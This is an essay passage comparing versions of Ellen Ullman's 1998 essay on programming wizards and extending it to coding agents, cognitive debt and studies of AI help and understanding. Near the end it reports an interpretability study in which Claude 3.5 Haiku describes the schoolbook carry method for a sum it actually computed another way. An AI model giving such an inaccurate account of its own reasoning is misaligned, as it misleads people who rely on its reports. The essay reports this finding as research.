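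She also cut the details of AppWizard's output, including the 36 classes and most of the list of features. These details had shown how much a programmer would have to study to understand what three minutes of clicking had produced. Without them, a reader has to take her word that the wizard hides anything difficult.

Much of the case against vendors is gone too, including the charge that programmers inherit a vendor's assumptions. The book makes a more practical complaint instead. Ullman had been installing test versions of Windows NT, which Microsoft sent to developers as binary code. When something failed, she couldn't tell whether the bug was in her program or in Microsoft's. This is a stronger argument for readable source code than anything in the original, because it describes a problem that programmers face in ordinary work and can't avoid by being clever or careful.

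The added story also weakens her case against Microsoft, because it shows that some of the trouble was her own doing. She had installed some of the test versions and skipped others, so that her computer was "a wreck of incompatible modules". In the 1998 text, the difficulty of removing Windows had looked like Microsoft's determination to protect her from herself. The revision also introduces another error about the layers of the system by describing Windows NT as using code from Windows 95 on top of DOS, whereas the original had kept the two installations separate.

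The book also keeps Ullman's praise of source code but cuts her warning about how little of it a reader can absorb, so open source looks like a more complete remedy than it did in 1998. The cut doesn't solve the difficulty, because Naur's compiler group is as much of a problem for the revised text as for the original.

The revised text also omits the dream of an interface with easier and harder levels. The idea was vague, but it was the essay's only proposal for improving the tools themselves. Without it, the essay offers programmers who dislike wizards only the option of switching to a system like Linux, and it offers beginners no path from wizards to such a system.

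A few changed words in the story about the redesigned UNIX product alter its moral. In Salon, the UNIX programmers could fix the faults because they were "accustomed to having to know". In the book they are "accustomed to not knowing". The Salon wording implies that they had a sense of duty, and perhaps that they already had the knowledge, whereas the book's wording implies that they had the patience to face something inexplicable and keep reading. Patience better explains what they do in the story, and it is easier to square with Ullman's concession that nobody can know everything. The change also means that the chapter uses the same phrase for the danger and the cure, since a few pages earlier "not-knowing" is the seduction of the wizard. The two uses are consistent only if what matters is whether a programmer stops at not knowing, as the wizard's user does, or starts from it, as the UNIX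 programmers do.

Ullman also dropped the claim that people have "little choice" between using old systems and throwing them away, and the argument is sounder without it. But the book still describes the air traffic system as "soon-to-fail", under the date 1998, although Host kept running long after it was predicted to fail.

The ending changes most. The Salon text closes on the blurred screen at the Netscape party, after a night when Ullman could almost believe that releasing the code was enough. In the book, she can't convince herself of this even for the night. She walks home, logs on and looks through some routines in the Linux source code, which she never does in the original. Then she joins an online forum where programmers from around the world propose changes to the code. Experts and novices take part together, some frightened and some boastful. She now realizes that she was drawn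 to Linux partly by "the society of programmers, talking."

This brings the remedy closer to what helps Ullman in both versions, which is other engineers' explanations. In the new ending, she says openly that understanding a program depends on a community as well as on access to the text. This also makes her argument more fragile, because a forum, like a company, can lose its experts when they stop talking, move on or die.

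Kwon (2019), in *Code and Forget, Code and Forget*, took a different point from the chapter. She quoted the passage about programmers who come and go, using the book's wording, which omits the warning about the limits of reading, and she left out Microsoft and the wizards. Kwon recalled a professor's story about a former colleague at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an expert in flight software safety who refused to board a plane because she knew too much about its bugs. People understood that software well, Kwon wrote, and she wondered about the abandoned code that was still running and that nobody remembered.

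## From wizards to AI, 2017 to 2026

Ullman connected her worries about code to AI. In 2017, while promoting *Life in Code*, she told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning meant "programs that write programs that write programs", until the original authors may not know what is happening. *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (Lebkowsky and Ullman, 2017) is a discussion of the book held that October on the WELL, an early online community. In it, she wrote that the programmers see the results but not how the code produced them, and that people are losing "agency".

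Her remark about results is more accurate than the one about programs writing programs. To make a machine-learning model, programmers write a training program. It runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to bring its answers closer to the right ones. There is usually one training program rather than a long chain of them, and it produces a set of weights, not another program that a person could read. The programmers know how the training program works because they wrote it, but that doesn't mean they know how the finished weights turn a question into an answer.

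The losses in the 1998 essay involved systems that someone had understood. Somebody at Microsoft understood the code AppWizard generated, and IBM's engineers had once understood the microcode in the air traffic computers. Nobody has ever understood a large trained model in that way, so no retired experts can be hired to explain one.

This undermines a hope Ullman expresses in the closing chapters of *Life in Code*. She wants people outside the industry to learn a little programming so they realize that people wrote the algorithms around them and can change them. She conceded to Lopatto, in *How Silicon Valley's past predicts its future*, that this would become "less and less true" with machine learning. She didn't oppose the technology itself. In the book's last chapter, she hears a startup pitch software that searches medical scans for anomalies, and thinks she would have gone to talk to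 the founders if she'd had money to invest.

Ullman also worried about her own profession. She told Knowledge at Wharton that companies were automating the easiest programming, with tools that write tools that create web pages, and that she had no answer except to "send up an alert". Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code with little human direction, have since extended this automation far beyond web pages. Her phrase about programs that write programs fits these agents better than it fit machine learning.

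### A wizard and a coding agent

AppWizard's user made choices in six dialog boxes, and the same choices always gave the same code, because Microsoft's engineers had written the pieces in advance. A coding agent's user describes what she wants in ordinary language and may get two different programs from the same request. Haldar compares agents with compilers in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*. Nobody inspects a compiler's output, because a programmer who loses the binary can produce it again from the source. He writes that programmers usually can't yet throw away an agent's code, keep the specification and regenerate the program with confidence, though they already can for some kinds of app.

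Predictable output was also easier to learn about. AppWizard gave all its users much the same skeleton, so one textbook could explain it to all of them. Ullman got past NO ROM BASIC with the help of an FAQ, which somebody had written because many PCs could produce that message. An agent writes its code for one project, so a programmer who gets stuck in it is unlikely to find an existing explanation of the problem.

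There is also far more code to explain. AppWizard ran once, at the start, and left the programmer to write the rest. An agent can write the rest too, and can keep rewriting the program for as long as anyone uses it. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, the design engineer Litt speaks of agents submitting changes of 50,000 lines at a time, though he meant this as an illustration, not a measurement. Just 26 changes of that size would equal the 1.3 million lines that FAA programmers once read by hand.

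In a survey of practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code. More of them relied on manual review (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%). These habits are self-reported, and people can check code without understanding it; 64.2% named reduced understanding of the generated code as a problem. One interviewee had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar tools and could verify what the project did but not its code. Another occasionally submitted AI code without reviewing it properly.

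Even so, unlike Ullman, these programmers have a reason to read the generated code. AppWizard's skeleton compiled and ran at once, whereas only 44.5% of the respondents mostly or completely trusted AI code they hadn't modified. This reason will weaken as agents become more reliable, and programmers will then have working code and a deadline, as Ullman did.

The biggest difference is probably that a programmer can question an agent. AppWizard supplied comments and a ReadMe file. An agent can read thousands of lines of code that would exhaust a human reader and explain in plain English what they do. That kind of help got Ullman unstuck both times. According to *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 78.1% of respondents used AI to explain code, and 15 of the 20 interviewees asked it for explanations before delegating unfamiliar work.

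Ullman answered the storage objection by saying that people can't get knowledge back out of code. AI agents make that much less true of what a program does, but they help less with why it does it. In a tax program, an agent can find an odd rule, but the reason for it may be in a statute or in the memory of someone who has retired. The agent can still suggest a plausible reason, but the programmer can't check it against the code.

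It is also unclear how much the explanations help. Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, observed ten advanced student developers as they extended a sizable program they didn't know, five of them with AI. When they got stuck, the AI helped in some cases and hindered in others, and ten people are too few to show which is more common. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, a 2026 experiment on reading Java code, found that AI assistance made the work feel easier but increased the readers' measured workload, regardless of their experience or the size of the code. Some of the extra effort went into checking the AI's output against the code. The researchers also suspect that the readers skipped tracing the code step by step, which would have helped them build their own picture of the program. If so, an explanation can answer a programmer's question but leave her with less understanding than if she had worked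 it out herself.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. In February 2026 the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey took up a newer term, "cognitive debt", for the growing gap between what a program does and what the people responsible for it understand. Storey (2026) argues in *Cognitive debt* that this debt is in the developers' minds rather than in the code. An agent may therefore write clear code and still leave its users unable to say what the program is supposed to do or how to change it. Storey bases her argument on Naur's view that the real program is the programmers' theory of it.

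Storey's example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, she found nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The team reached this point within a semester, whereas in Ullman's story it takes years, as programmers leave and others take over. But Storey doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, and students in a hurry could get into this state writing code by hand.

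Storey recommends that at least one person on a team fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and that teams record both what they changed and why. The record would preserve some of what Ullman thought code left out. In a follow-up, *Cognitive debt revisited* (2026), Storey adds that AI might make a team's thinking more visible if used deliberately, and she asks readers for practices that work in real teams.

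Litt took up the term on July 1, 2026, in a talk at a conference for AI engineers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who was there, highlighted the talk's central phrase, "understand to participate". Litt thinks programmers should understand an agent's code because studying one change gives them ideas for the next, while people a few layers removed from the work have different and poorer ideas. Many people assume that programmers need this understanding to catch the agent's mistakes, but Litt expects agents to do more and more of that checking themselves, and he is glad of it.

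Litt's argument is close to Ullman's 1998 claim that people who don't understand a program can run it but can't rethink it. It holds up better as agents improve than an argument that depends on agents making mistakes. Its weakness is that a better agent might also supply the next idea. Litt can reply that people who want a creative part in the work will still need to understand it. That is a good reason for them to learn, but it doesn't show that the program would suffer if they didn't.

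Litt's practical proposals bear more directly on Ullman's essay. He has agents write a short lesson about each change, which explains the background, sometimes with a small simulation, before going through the code. The lesson ends with a five-question quiz, and he doesn't send the code to colleagues until he has passed it. A coworker had once asked him a basic question about a change he thought he had understood, and he couldn't answer. When he wanted to move his website to a new framework, the agent Claude wrote a script that seemed to work, but reading it gave him no feel for what it did. He then had Claude build an interface that carried out the move step by step while he watched the files change. Ullman dreamed in 1998 of an interface with easier and harder levels, and Litt's tools are a modest version of it, made for one person and one task. His evidence that they work is his own experience.

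Haldar replied to Litt that "debt" is a loaded word. Mortgages let people buy houses years before they could pay cash, and finance calls borrowing "leverage" because it multiplies both gains and losses. He has worked at startups where finding a product that customers wanted mattered more than tidy code, and he thinks technical debt is worth taking on in that situation. He suggests judging cognitive debt the same way. He points out that nobody who writes an app understands the compiler, the processor and the physics beneath it. Like the defenders of modularity, he thinks the purpose of abstraction is to let programmers forget the layers below. He says they should understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision they are making.

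The comparison with leverage is useful, but a mortgage borrower knows how much she owes and at what rate. Storey lists as an open research question how to measure cognitive debt, and her students discovered theirs only when they couldn't go on. The debt may also fall to someone other than the borrower, as when a founder sells the company and leaves the next team to work out the code.

Haldar himself supplies the best argument against too much borrowing. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", about operators who watched over largely automatic industrial plants. Automation took over the routine work and left the operators to deal with rare emergencies, for which they no longer got any practice. Haldar thinks coding agents put programmers in the same position, because the agents can do most of the work but still need supervision. A programmer who only supervises agents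 doesn't get the practice in reading code that Ullman's UNIX programmers had.

Storey and Haldar make arguments strikingly similar to Ullman's, but they draw on Naur rather than her, and no prominent work on AI appears to cite the Salon essay.

### Experiments on AI help and understanding

Ullman had only an anecdote, but researchers have since run controlled trials. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a programming library that was new to them, some with AI help and some without. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a paper that reviews such trials, the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. They also didn't finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that engineers who asked the AI questions tended to score better than those who handed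 it the work. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand their own programs. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools and gave them up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. One tool was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only general snippets of at most five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that a test would follow.

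The students then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted, mostly without being able to look at it. For example, they had to pick out the functions it contained or say how changing a certain line would affect the page. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button and a new way to win, using only the chatbot.

People who used the agent did the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Beginners with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, a difference that the finished page would not have shown.

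The last task fits Ullman's story of the Windows programmers less neatly, because the agent's users did slightly better at it. They had started from a better program, which seems to have made up for understanding it less. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first programs were equally accurate, the chatbot's users did better. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because the tools had affected the accuracy of those first programs, so the groups being compared were no longer matched by random assignment. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by mid-2026. A newer model might write better code, but that alone wouldn't lead users to read the code.

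AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. Here too, participants had chosen how to use the assistant. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

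Both programming trials concern one of Ullman's two mechanisms, in which people never learn how the code works. Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned less about a library that other people understood, like users of AppWizard, while Balepur and colleagues' students learned less about programs that nobody else understood either. Neither trial tests what happens when experienced staff leave, which would take years to study. But a team that never understood its program has little to pass on, so its successors start with the problem that Ullman thought took several generations of programmers to develop.

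### Source code and model weights

A program written by a coding agent is still source code, however little its owner understands it. She can read it, test it, change a line and see what happens, or publish it for others to study. This code can provide what Ullman hoped for from open source if somebody takes the time.

The AI model that wrote the program is harder to read than the program itself. Some companies publish their models' weights, and people often call these models open source. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, experiment on it or train it further without the company's permission. This gives users some of the independence from vendors that Ullman wanted. But the weights are billions of numbers with no names or comments, and they contain no passage that a reader could look up to explain a given answer.

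In this respect, published weights resemble the binary-only UNIX that Ullman complained about. But the companies that sold UNIX had its source code and could have released it, whereas no such code exists for a model's behavior. The closest equivalent is the training program together with the training data. Releasing both would show how the weights were produced, but not how they work.

Ullman told Literary Hub that the algorithms governing people's lives may or may not be biased, and that "we can't tell because they are not open to public view." Making a conventional program's code public would do much to settle the question. To check a model for bias, people would have to test it on many cases and compare the answers, which they can often do without the weights. They can also train a model further and see that its answers change, without learning how it produced either the old answers or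 the new ones.

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and the numbers it computes as it runs to work out how it arrives at its answers. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that examined how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one estimating the answer's size and the other working out its last digit, which together gave 95. No programmer had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

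The team had recovered a piece of knowledge that no person had put into the model, which is more than Ullman thought anyone could get out of ordinary code. But the piece was small, and tracing even a short prompt took hours of skilled work. The model's answer also shows a limit to asking an AI system to explain itself. A programmer can check an agent's explanation of a program against the source code, but she has no such text for checking a model's explanation of its own reasoning.
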